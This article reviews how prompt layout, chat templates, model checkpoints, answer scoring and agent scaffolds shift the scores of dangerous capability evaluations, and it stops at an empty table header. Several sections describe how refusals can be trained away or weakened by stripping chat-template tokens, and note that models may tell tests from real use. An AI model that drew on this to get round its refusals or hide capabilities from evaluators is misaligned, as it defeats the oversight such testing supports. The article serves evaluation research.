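# How prompt format, chat templates and choice of checkpoint affect dangerous capability evaluations

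## What does a dangerous capability evaluation measure, and what can distort it?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests how far an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example by assisting with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers, government institutes and independent organisations run these tests on large language models, and the results inform decisions about whether to release a model and which safeguards to put around it. A score depends on the model's ability, but also on how the evaluators formatted the question, which version of the model they loaded and how they marked the answer.

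These tests are now part of company policy and European regulation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counted 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing severe AI risks in 2025. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to evaluate their most advanced models before putting them on the market, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable.

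That decision depends on what a person can do with a model as well as on the model's skill. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno frames the question as what a model enables a particular actor to accomplish, given the expertise, money and equipment the actor already has. Musheno cites a study in which the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a frontier model as for people with only the internet. Yet in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. A test score is therefore evidence about one of the steps that lead to harm.

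A score that is too low can do more harm than one that is too high. If the score is too high, a developer delays a release or adds unnecessary safeguards, and later testing can correct the mistake. If it is too low, the developer may release a dangerous model with weak protection. If the developer has also published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall them.

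A low score can also end the checking early. Under the EU chapter, a new model needs no independent external evaluation if the company may treat it as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on a set of quick benchmarks. The chapter calls for a safety margin to cover measurement error, but evaluators have made errors too large for any ordinary margin to cover. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, a review of developers' published evaluations, describes an older case in which Meta took poor results on cyberattack tests as evidence that its model lacked dangerous skills. Other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model wasn't dangerous, but its evidence for that was worthless.

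Those researchers were doing elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. Testing that leaves the score below what the model can do is called under-elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* reports that good elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. But too much tuning can inflate the score by fitting prompts to the test questions themselves. *Best Practice* (2026), joint guidance from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States and the EU, therefore advises evaluators to tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another.

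A model may fail a dangerous capability test and still have the capability, even when the testing is careful. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, says that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Bengio and colleagues raise the newer concern that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

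### Ability and willingness

A model that gives no useful answer may lack the answer, or may have it and decline to give it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account under which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". The paper also separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it). Evaluators observe only performance and have to infer competence from it, and the inference fails when the model did not "try".

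The technical word for willingness is propensity. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may show while completing them. "Willingness" here means a tendency in a model's outputs, without implying that the model has wishes or motives.

A model's propensities can affect its capability scores. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) presents benchmarks for four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to give opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance. For instance, a model that communicates well but has little tendency to manipulate is less likely to succeed at a persuasion task, and an evaluator who saw only the result could mistake that restraint for a lack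 of skill.

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models in chemistry and biology. They separately measured what each model knew (using four-option questions), how well it held its limits under sustained pressure from an automated adversary, and how usable its output was when it complied. Models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in resistance. Models that resisted strongly did not produce less usable output when they did comply, and correlations among the three measures across models ranged only from 0.33 to 0.56. The sample is small, but regardless of its size, a knowledge score alone overstates the risk from a model that refuses, and a refusal rate alone understates the risk from a model that seldom complies but gives real help when it does.

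### One model, several versions

The balance between a model's ability and its willingness shifts during training. A developer first trains the model to continue text from a vast body of writing, which produces the base model. Most of the model's factual knowledge comes from this stage. A base model given a question may answer it or continue with a second question, because quiz questions often come in lists.

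The company next trains the model on examples of instructions and good responses. The resulting instruction-tuned model treats a question as something to answer. Further training teaches it to refuse harmful requests, which produces the safety-tuned model, usually the version released to the public. Companies often mix these two kinds of training, so instruction-tuned and safety-tuned models are not always clearly distinct.

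For testing, the company may also make a helpful-only model, a version trained to comply with every request so that refusals don't hide ability. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) reported testing several helpful-only snapshots, several safety-tuned ones and the final release candidate. The European Commission's chapter calls for evaluation teams to have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model if one exists.

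A model labelled helpful-only may still refuse harmful prompts. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study from a research fellowship programme that Anthropic supports, found that the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused them, and that the helpful-only Opus 4.5 did so to a lesser extent. It also found refusals in some base models whose only instruction training was on harmless mathematics. Evaluators therefore still need to count refusals when they use a helpful-only or base model.

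### One question in four forms

Each version of the model is meant to receive a different kind of text. The table shows a harmless question in four common forms. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a chat template adds special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends.

| Form | Text that reaches the model | Output that counts as correct |
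|---|---|---|
| Bare text | What is the largest planet in the Solar System? | Jupiter, somewhere in the continuation |
| Few-shot | Two other planet questions, each followed by its answer, then: What is the largest planet in the Solar System? Answer: | Jupiter |
| Chat template | A marker that opens the user's turn; the question; a marker that closes the user's turn; a marker that opens the assistant's turn | A reply that names Jupiter |
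| Multiple-choice | The question, then: A. Saturn, B. Jupiter, C. Neptune, D. Earth. Answer: | B |

The knowledge required is nearly the same in every row, although in the multiple-choice form the model only has to recognise the answer. The rows differ in how plainly the text signals that an answer should come next and what shape it should take. The worked examples in a few-shot prompt give a base model a pattern to continue. Similarly, the template's markers cue a tuned model to answer, because its developer trained it on conversations that contained them. Evaluators often combine these forms, for example by putting a multiple-choice question with worked examples inside a chat template.

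Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, which helps explain why hazardous-knowledge tests use them. One such test is WMDP, a set of 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Open-ended questions, where the model writes its own answer, are harder to mark, but they test something closer to what a malicious user would want from the model.

### Two ways to mark an answer

One way of scoring never lets the model write anything. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the evaluator can read off those probabilities for the listed options. If an option *y* consists of several tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, and *x* is the prompt, its log-likelihood is a sum:

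log p(*y* | *x*) = log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + …

The evaluator takes the option with the highest total as the model's answer. Every extra token lowers the total, so long options are at a disadvantage. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics test, corrects for this by normalising for length. A simpler variant compares only the letters A to D.

The other way is to let the model generate text and grade what it writes. A program may look for an exact match or search the reply for an answer letter. For longer answers, a human expert or a second language model applies a marking scheme. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that probability scoring is more common for models that have completed only their first stage of training, which have not learned a question-and-answer format, while exact match on generated text is standard after tuning.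 CompMath-MCQ graded generated text for closed models because their probabilities were not accessible.

The scoring method can change a model's score on a hazardous question. Suppose the correct option is B, and the model gives B a probability of 40%, the other three letters 15% in total, and the word "I", which would begin a refusal, 45%. Probability scoring compares only the four letters, so it marks the answer correct. If the model instead writes out its most likely text, it begins with "I", refuses and scores zero.

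Real gaps can be as wide, and either scoring method can give the higher score. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. On one benchmark, Google's Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by option probability and 45.7% when a program extracted answers from its text. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by option probability and 85.9% by text extraction. Qwen probably scored lower by probability partly because it normally reasons in writing before it answers, and probability scoring doesn't let it. Berriche and colleagues conclude that neither method is consistently better. An evaluator who wants to avoid underestimating a model has reason to run both where possible.

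Grading also introduces errors. Jin and colleagues used a language model to score open-ended answers and compared its scores with those of three human experts. The grader model ranked the answers in broadly the same order as the experts, but on a 100-point scale it scored them 23.8 points higher for resistance to pressure and 18.4 points higher for harmfulness. The researchers therefore use the automated scores to rank models, not to state how dangerous any one model is.

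### Confounds and a simple formula

A confound is anything in the test, other than the model's ability, that changes the score, such as a refusal or a format error. The European Commission's chapter requires enough engineering support to find the software bugs and refusals that "artificially" lower estimates. The international network's guidance also lists a wrongly configured chat template as a fault, and warns that such problems are hard to spot in an average score.

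A simple model, offered purely as an illustration, shows how these losses multiply:

**observed score = k(1 − r)(1 − p)**

Here *k* is the share of questions that the model can answer, *r* is the share that it refuses, and *p* is the share of the remaining answers that the evaluator loses to format errors. If *k* is 60%, *r* is 50% and *p* is 10%, the observed score is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 27%, which is less than half of *k*.

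The formula makes the strong assumption that the three are independent, so that refusals and format errors are equally likely on questions the model can and cannot answer. In a test of 100 questions, the model might again be able to answer 60 but refuse 50. If all 50 refusals fall on answerable questions, ten of those remain, one is lost to formatting, and the score is 9%. If the refusals fall first on the 40 unanswerable questions, 50 answerable ones remain, five are lost to formatting, and the score is 45%. Dividing the score by (1 − *r*)(1 − *p*) to undo the losses would recover the true 60% under independence, but would give 20% in the first case and 100% in the second. It is safer to eliminate the refusals and errors and run the test again. The formula also ignores lucky guesses, which raise scores on multiple-choice tests. Blind guessing among four options earns about 25%.

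Format problems can remove nearly all of a model's score. In one benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, the test script limited the model's output to five tokens, but the service hosting OpenAI's GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The model still scored 0.3% because the marking program counted stray letters in the error messages as answers. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

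Leaving unreadable answers out of the calculation creates the opposite error. On another task, Gemma-4 gave only two answers out of 1,000 that the marking program could read, and both were right. The benchmark's rule counted only readable answers, so the reported score was 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompt, the output settings and the marking, the model scored 70.9%. This is why *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI, argues that a capability claim made without describing how the model was elicited is only a claim about a test configuration.

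### Two threat settings

Whether a refusal distorts the result or is part of it depends on who the evaluator is worried about. Two settings cover most cases.

In the service setting, a user reaches the model only through a company's app or programming interface. Jin and colleagues define such an adversary as someone with general scientific literacy, no specialist knowledge and no laboratory, who can query a commercial model repeatedly over many turns. The model's refusals and any filters the company runs around it are real obstacles to this person. In their tests, filters provided much of the protection for some services, with silent blocking outside the model reaching 78.6% at its highest. An evaluator studying this setting should test the safety-tuned model with its safeguards on, and should keep pressing after a first refusal, since a determined user would.

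In the weights setting, a person has the model's weights and can retrain them. The developer may have published the weights, or someone may have stolen them. The company's filters do not come with the weights, and the person can try to train the refusals away. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish test results from before and after adding safeguards, because tests without safeguards estimate the harm possible with unrestricted access. Even those tests only approximate the worst case, since testers cannot be sure they have brought out everything a model can do.

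The European Commission's chapter requires elicitation to at least match what the relevant misuse actors could manage themselves. For the model in the worked example, 27% may fairly describe what a casual user gets from the service on a first attempt. Someone who had the weights, trained away the refusals and fixed the formatting would have a model that answers 60% of the questions, and perhaps more if the retraining also taught it something new.

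## How much do layout, worked examples and scaffolds change a score?

The layout of a question can change which answer a model gives, even when the marking program reads every answer correctly. Layout covers punctuation, capital letters, line breaks and whether the options are labelled with letters or numbers, none of which affects what the question means.

### Punctuation and spacing

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a small grammar that generates many layouts of the same prompt. Each prompt consists of fields, each with a descriptor (such as "Passage"), a separator (such as a colon) and a slot for the text. Other rules govern the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. Two layouts are equivalent if they have the same fields with the same descriptors, whatever the capitalisation, separators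 and spacing. For example, "Passage: … Answer: …" is equivalent to "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …", but not to a layout that replaces "Passage" with "Text".

The researchers then measured the spread, which is the highest accuracy across equivalent layouts minus the lowest. They tested older models (Meta's LLaMA-2, Falcon-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5) on 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks. With ten random layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, on LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. A spread measured from ten layouts is a lower bound on the full range, and for about 17% of tasks the researchers expected ten more layouts to widen it by at least another five points.

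One task asked the model to sort short passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The lower figure is far below chance, so the layout with colons was pushing the model towards wrong answers. The researchers compared the probabilities of the four options instead of having the model write an answer, so unreadable output can't explain the low score.

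A layout that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout 14% of the time. In most of those reversals, both results were statistically significant. An evaluator who uses one layout for every model may therefore favour whichever model that layout happens to suit.

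Evaluators also can't reliably improve a layout by small steps. Sclar and colleagues tested chains of three layouts, each one small change away from the last. Accuracy moved steadily in one direction in about a third of the chains, which is what random shuffling would produce. Finding a high score therefore takes a broad sample of layouts. Their search program, FormatSpread, splits its trials evenly between searching for the best layout and searching for the worst, and gives more trials to the likeliest candidates for each.

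### Newer models and attempted remedies

Large models have since become much less sensitive to layout. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) tested similar layouts on 52 tasks with eight open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters. It also tested two far larger models on ten of the tasks. The average spread on those ten was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 3.2 for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3. Even the large models had spreads of 8 to 10 points on some individual tasks.

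Xie, Liang and colleagues, in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, found that higher average performance went with lower variance across 132,000 prompt variants. Some of this may be arithmetic, since a score of 98% has less room to vary than a score of 50% on a hard test. Dangerous capability evaluations matter most when a model scores in the middle range, so stable scores on easy tests offer only limited reassurance.

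The main purpose of the comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues was to find out which remedies work. The most successful, Batch Calibration, corrects for the way a prompt can tilt a model towards one option regardless of the question. It takes the log-probability of each option and subtracts the average for that option over a batch of questions:

adjusted score of *y* = log p(*y* | *x*, *C*) − average over the batch of log p(*y* | *x*′, *C*)

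Here *x* is the question, *x*′ stands for each question in the batch, and *C* is everything else in the prompt, including the layout and any worked examples. Suppose the batch averages are −0.5 for option A and −1.5 for option B, so the prompt favours A. On one question, the model scores A at −0.7 and B at −1.0, so the uncorrected answer is A. Subtracting the batch averages gives −0.2 for A and +0.5 for B, which changes the answer to B.

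Batch Calibration raised accuracy on all eight open models and significantly reduced the spread on six. But it treats any general preference for A as a bias, even though A may be the right answer to most of the questions. On test sets built so that one answer was correct for 90% of the questions, its performance fell more than that of any other method.

Fine-tuning the models on questions in many layouts raised accuracy a good deal but significantly reduced the spread on only one of the eight models. Averaging the option probabilities over several layouts reduced the spread on four, but it lowered accuracy somewhat because one bad layout could lower the average.

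Most of these methods need option probabilities, which the companies behind closed models often don't provide. An evaluator of a closed model can instead ask each question in several layouts and take the majority answer. Voting reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. The average spread fell to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, and accuracy barely changed. Voting is therefore a good way to estimate typical performance, but it's less suited to estimating the worst case, since a malicious user needs only one layout that works. Reporting the best layout's score is biased upward, because some layouts come out on top by luck.

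### Is the spread just a marking error?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are marked. A model may give the right answer in a form the marking program doesn't recognise, and changing the layout may change how often that happens. Comparing the probabilities of the answer options can also miss what the model would have written in a free response.

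To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. They marked the answers by the conventional methods and then again with a judge, a second language model that was given the question and decided whether the response meant the same thing as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Google's Gemma 2 9B had accuracies between 25% and 90% depending on the template when the researchers compared option probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was about half a point.

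The order of the models also became more stable. Hua and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two templates put the models in the same order:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*K*(*K*² − 1))

*K* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. With four models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between templates was 0.30 with option probabilities and 0.92 with the judge. On the mathematics benchmark, the conventional program already recognised equivalent expressions and the two methods gave almost the same result (0.959 and 0.965, for all seven models), so a judge is unnecessary if the marking program is good enough.

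This is strong evidence that bad marking explains much of the spread, but it can't explain all of it. The best evidence for this limit comes from the same experiment, in which human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, but for only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model wrote its most likely text each time, so random sampling didn't cause these differences. The correlation between templates on GPQA, for the same four open models, also rose only to 0.50 with the judge.

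Agreement across 12 templates is a strict standard, and a small model probably guesses at many GPQA questions. Guesses can flip between right and wrong when the template changes, yet leave the average score almost unchanged. These flips still matter to an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can handle one particular step of a dangerous process, because that result may depend on the template even when the benchmark average doesn't.

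The two 2025 experiments seem to disagree about whether option probabilities give stable scores. For Gemma 2 9B, Seleznyov and colleagues found a standard deviation across layouts of about 16 points when the model wrote its answer and only 1.5 when they ranked the options by probability. Hua and colleagues found option probabilities to be the unstable method. The results differ partly because Seleznyov's team required written answers to match exactly, while Hua's accepted any equivalent wording. The worked examples may matter too. Seleznyov's team put two in every prompt, laid out like the question, which probably made the expected form of the answer clear and steadied the probabilities. The tasks also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation.

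For hazardous-knowledge tests such as WMDP, the objection is a reason to check the marking first, because they use multiple-choice questions, where Hua's team found the largest differences between marking methods. A judge can also make mistakes. Jin and colleagues found that theirs gave much higher harmfulness ratings than human experts did. But comparing an answer with a known key is easier than rating harm, and in Hua's experiment the judge agreed closely with human annotators. Once the marking is sound, any remaining spread in scores comes from the model's answers, and the evaluator needs several layouts to measure it.

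There is less evidence on alignment tests, which measure traits such as honesty and flattery. In a small 2026 experiment, researchers rephrased the prompts of three such tests and ran them on 14 models. Many scores changed, but the direction varied by test and model, and stronger models' scores were not consistently more stable. Each test had only two or three base prompts, so the data were too noisy to show much more than that phrasing can matter.

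### What worked examples supply

A worked example can show the model the task and the answer format, and it can also supply information the model lacks. For example, a prompt might contain two solved problems that convert ounces to grams, followed by a third for the model to solve. The solved problems show that the task is conversion and that the answer should be a bare number. A model that lacked the conversion factor, about 28.3 grams per ounce, could also work it out from them.

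Clarifying the task or the format removes a confound, because the model could already do the work and lacked only a clear statement of what the evaluator wanted. Supplying knowledge changes what the test measures. If the examples in a troubleshooting test show how to diagnose the problem, the score reflects the model and those examples combined. Including such examples is reasonable when someone misusing the model would have similar material, but misleading when only the evaluator's in-house expert could have written them.

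Layout still matters when a prompt includes more examples. In tests by Sclar and colleagues, LLaMA-2-70B's scores varied across layouts by at least 29 points on a quarter of the tasks with one example, and by at least 31 points with five. The largest spread fell only from 87.6 points to 84.1. An extra example gives the model more evidence about the task, but it also repeats any oddities in the layout.

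The order of the examples can also change the output, so Sclar's team and Seleznyov's team each fixed one selection of examples and one order before comparing layouts. This isolates the effect of layout but leaves the effect of order unmeasured. Five examples can be arranged in 120 orders, and a score from a single order reflects only one of them. The answers in the examples matter too. If the correct option is B in all five, the prompt may push the model towards B, which is the kind of bias that Batch Calibration is meant to subtract.

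Worked examples probably help a base model more than a tuned one, because a base model has to infer the task from the prompt. A tuned model already treats a question as something to answer, so it should need examples mainly for the format. These experiments don't test that prediction, because every prompt contained at least one example. They do show that tuning doesn't always remove sensitivity to layout, since the scores of Falcon-7B-Instruct, a tuned model, still varied widely between layouts with both one and five examples.

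An evaluator can measure the effect of examples by running part of the test without any, then with several selections of examples in several orders. If the score rises sharply with the first example and then levels off, that example probably helped by showing the format. If the score keeps rising as the examples cover more of the subject, they may be supplying knowledge.

### Scaffolds

Many dangerous capability evaluations, especially in cybersecurity, require the model to act over many steps. These evaluations need a scaffold, which is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated steps or several attempts. A scaffold can change a large modern model's score far more than punctuation does.

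*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks that require web searches, file reading and multi-step reasoning. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool in a single loop. In Planner-Actor-Rater, one role breaks down the task, another carries out the pieces, and a third reviews progress and can send work back. In Planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without tools and then starts afresh to carry it out. The same model plays every role.

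Starace registered the hypotheses in advance and ran five models on 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts per question. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. Software errors crashed some Claude runs, so two columns leave out the runs with the main error.

| Model | Level 1, faulty runs removed | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, faulty runs removed |
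|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap was for Opus 4.7 at Level 2, where accuracy was 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, excluding crashed runs. Counting those runs as failures shrinks the gap from 28 points to 14, but this makes the two planning scaffolds look worse than they were, because the fault hit them hardest. Excluding the runs may make them look better than they were, because the fault occurred when a web request went wrong, and such tasks may be harder than average. The true gap may well lie between 14 and 28 points.

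ReAct also had a web browser instead of the search tool and lacked a text editor, so the Opus gap combines the effects of the scaffold's structure and its tools. Haiku 4.5 provides clearer evidence about structure. At Level 1, it scored only 22.6% with planner-then-executor, clearly below its score with Planner-Actor-Rater, which had identical tools.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Within the Claude family, this held on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap. Evaluators can't assume that a capable model will make up for a poor scaffold, particularly on difficult tasks, which are the ones that bear on severe harm.

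No scaffold was best for every model either. Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct at Level 2 for the Claude models once the faulty runs were excluded, but its advantage for Gemini and GPT-5.5 was too small to distinguish from chance. Starace expected planning ahead to help with tasks that involve documents, but it didn't. A higher number of tool calls is also poor evidence of better elicitation. Across the five models at Level 2, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 6.4 for planner-then-executor, yet it recovered less often after a tool error (38% of the time, compared with 51%).

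The models ran with reasoning off in every run to save money, so the gaps might differ with it on. GAIA also doesn't test dangerous capabilities. Starace cites work by Gringras that found small scaffold effects on safety benchmarks when the question format stayed the same. The GAIA result is most relevant to hazard tests with the same structure, such as a simulated network intrusion in which a model must search, run code and recover from errors.

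### Do different scaffolds agree about which model is better?

Evaluators often compare a new model with an older one whose risk they have already accepted. A scaffold that lowers every score equally might not affect that comparison. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scaffolds preserve the order of models. It analysed nearly 30,000 task attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds, along with a smaller collection of results from elsewhere.

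Their statistic, inter-scaffold reliability, works like a measure of agreement between two examiners who mark the same candidates. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means that two scaffolds give the models similar relative standings on the same tasks. The researchers first fit a statistical model that divides the variation in results among several causes. They then compute:

reliability = (*M* + *T*/*n*) / (*M* + *T*/*n* + *S* + *E*/*n*)

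*M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, and *T* is the variance from models being better at some tasks than others. Two scaffolds running the same tasks share both *M* and *T*. *S* is the variance from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, *E* is the remaining variance, and *n* is the number of tasks. If *M* and *S* are equal and the test has very many tasks, the reliability is about 0.5.

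The median estimates ran from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results with code. At 0.852, the variance specific to individual scaffolds is roughly a sixth of the variance they share. At 0.151, it is more than five times as large as the shared variance, so a change of scaffold could easily change which model looks best. The low estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, partly because that benchmark had only two scaffolds and 13 models. The interval for CORE-Bench Hard runs from 0.631 to 0.947. Even with that uncertainty, evaluators have no good reason to assume agreement between scaffolds on a benchmark where nobody has measured it.

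Adding questions, the usual response to a noisy benchmark, reduces *T*/*n* and *E*/*n* but not *S*. Hardy and colleagues also calculated how reliably each benchmark ranks the underlying models, and found that infinitely many similar tasks would raise that reliability by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. The benchmarks ranked fixed pairs of model and scaffold very reliably, with values from 0.935 to 0.994. A leaderboard can therefore rank complete systems reliably while being nearly useless for comparing the models inside them.

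This statistic measures only how models score relative to one another, which is an important limit for dangerous capability evaluations. A scaffold that improved every model equally would leave the reliability unchanged, but it could move all of them past the level at which a company has promised stronger safeguards. Such thresholds depend on absolute scores, which Hardy and colleagues found to be less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

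They also found it likely (84% probability) that the choice of scaffold has more effect than the choice of model on which tasks get solved. Two scaffolds can have the same average and succeed on different tasks. Suppose one solves tasks 1 to 50 out of 100 and the other solves tasks 26 to 75. Each scores 50%, but the model has solved 75 tasks with one or the other. Some of the extra successes would be luck, since a second run with the same scaffold would also add a few. Repeated runs can separate luck from the effect of the scaffold. An evaluator who reports only the average across scaffolds leaves out how many tasks the model solved with at least one of them.

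### One model at 70% and at 100%

A striking current example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments whose rules and goal the player must discover without instructions. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3% on the standard set-up.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, defines two set-ups. The standard one is a minimal interface, identical for every company's model, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses features that the model's developer built for long tasks. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

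The fullest comparison is for an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
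| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The gap at low effort is 80 points, larger than the 76-point gap reported for punctuation changes in 2023. The set-up also changes how much reasoning effort seems to matter. Going from low to maximum effort more than triples the score on the standard set-up, but hardly changes it with the adapter because every score there is already near the ceiling. The adapter was also cheaper at maximum effort, at about $17,300 against $26,100, so the higher score didn't come from spending more. ARC Prize uses single runs without averaging, so differences of a point or two between rows mean little.

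The order of the leading models also changes. On the standard set-up, Claude Fable 5.2 scores about 80%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists the higher scores, has GPT-6.2 at 100% and Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about this over an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the official set-up because its reasoning was discarded after each action. As The Decoder reported, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical set-up along with the model, while ARC Prize replied that a uniform set-up keeps the comparison fair. Both are right, because they are answering different questions. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

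For a dangerous capability evaluation, the higher score is usually the relevant one. The model's own developer provides the features in the adapter, so anyone with access to them could use them to misuse the model more effectively. If ARC-AGI-3 were a hazard test with a threshold at 80%, GPT-6.2 Astra would have been judged safe on the standard set-up but unsafe with the adapter.

A scaffold can also make a model look more capable than it is. The Decoder describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built scaffold, scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The scaffold's builders had supplied much of the strategy, and it didn't transfer. An evaluator who builds a specialised scaffold for a cyberattack test should therefore try it on targets its builders have never seen. If the score falls sharply there, the original result reflects the builders'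 knowledge of the test more than what an attacker could do with the model elsewhere.

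## What does the chat template change?

Developers tune a model on conversations in its chat template, where the good answer or refusal comes right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model therefore learns to follow instructions, and to refuse harmful ones, when the template's tokens are present. An evaluator who removes or changes those tokens can weaken both behaviours.

### How refusal depends on particular tokens

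*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined hidden states, the numbers a model computes as it processes each token. In Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models, a simple linear rule could separate harmful from harmless content using the hidden states at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. This location makes sense because the model has by then processed the whole request and is about to begin its reply. When the researchers inserted the same tokens partway through responses, the signal was clearer the longer the response had run. But a model can contain such a signal without its refusals depending on it.

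Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, come closer to showing dependence. They took three small tuned models and trained them further on harmless instructions, to imitate a larger model. One copy of each model saw the instructions in its chat template, and another saw them as plain text. The researchers then computed each model's refusal direction, *r*:

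*r* = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) / ‖*m*₁ − *m*₀‖

Here *m*₁ is the average hidden state on harmful prompts at one layer, *m*₀ is the average on harmless prompts, and the division scales the result to length 1. Cosine similarity measures how far training moved this refusal direction, with 1 meaning no change. Harmless training in the chat template reduced the similarity to the original to 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama, while the same training in plain text left it at 0.97 or above.

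In a follow-up with 40 harmful prompts, the researchers added the original refusal direction back into the three models trained on plain text. Harmful compliance fell in all three, for example from 15% to 5% for Llama, so the direction influences refusal. But it can't be the whole mechanism, because after plain-text training Llama complied with more than twice as many harmful requests on one benchmark, even though its refusal direction had barely moved.

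### Removing the template piece by piece

Budathoki and colleagues also tested the three original models with parts of the template missing. They call these models "base", but the models are instruction-tuned and refuse harmful requests. The test used five prompts for each of 320 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. An automated classifier judged whether each response complied, and the table gives the percentage that did.

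| Format of the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
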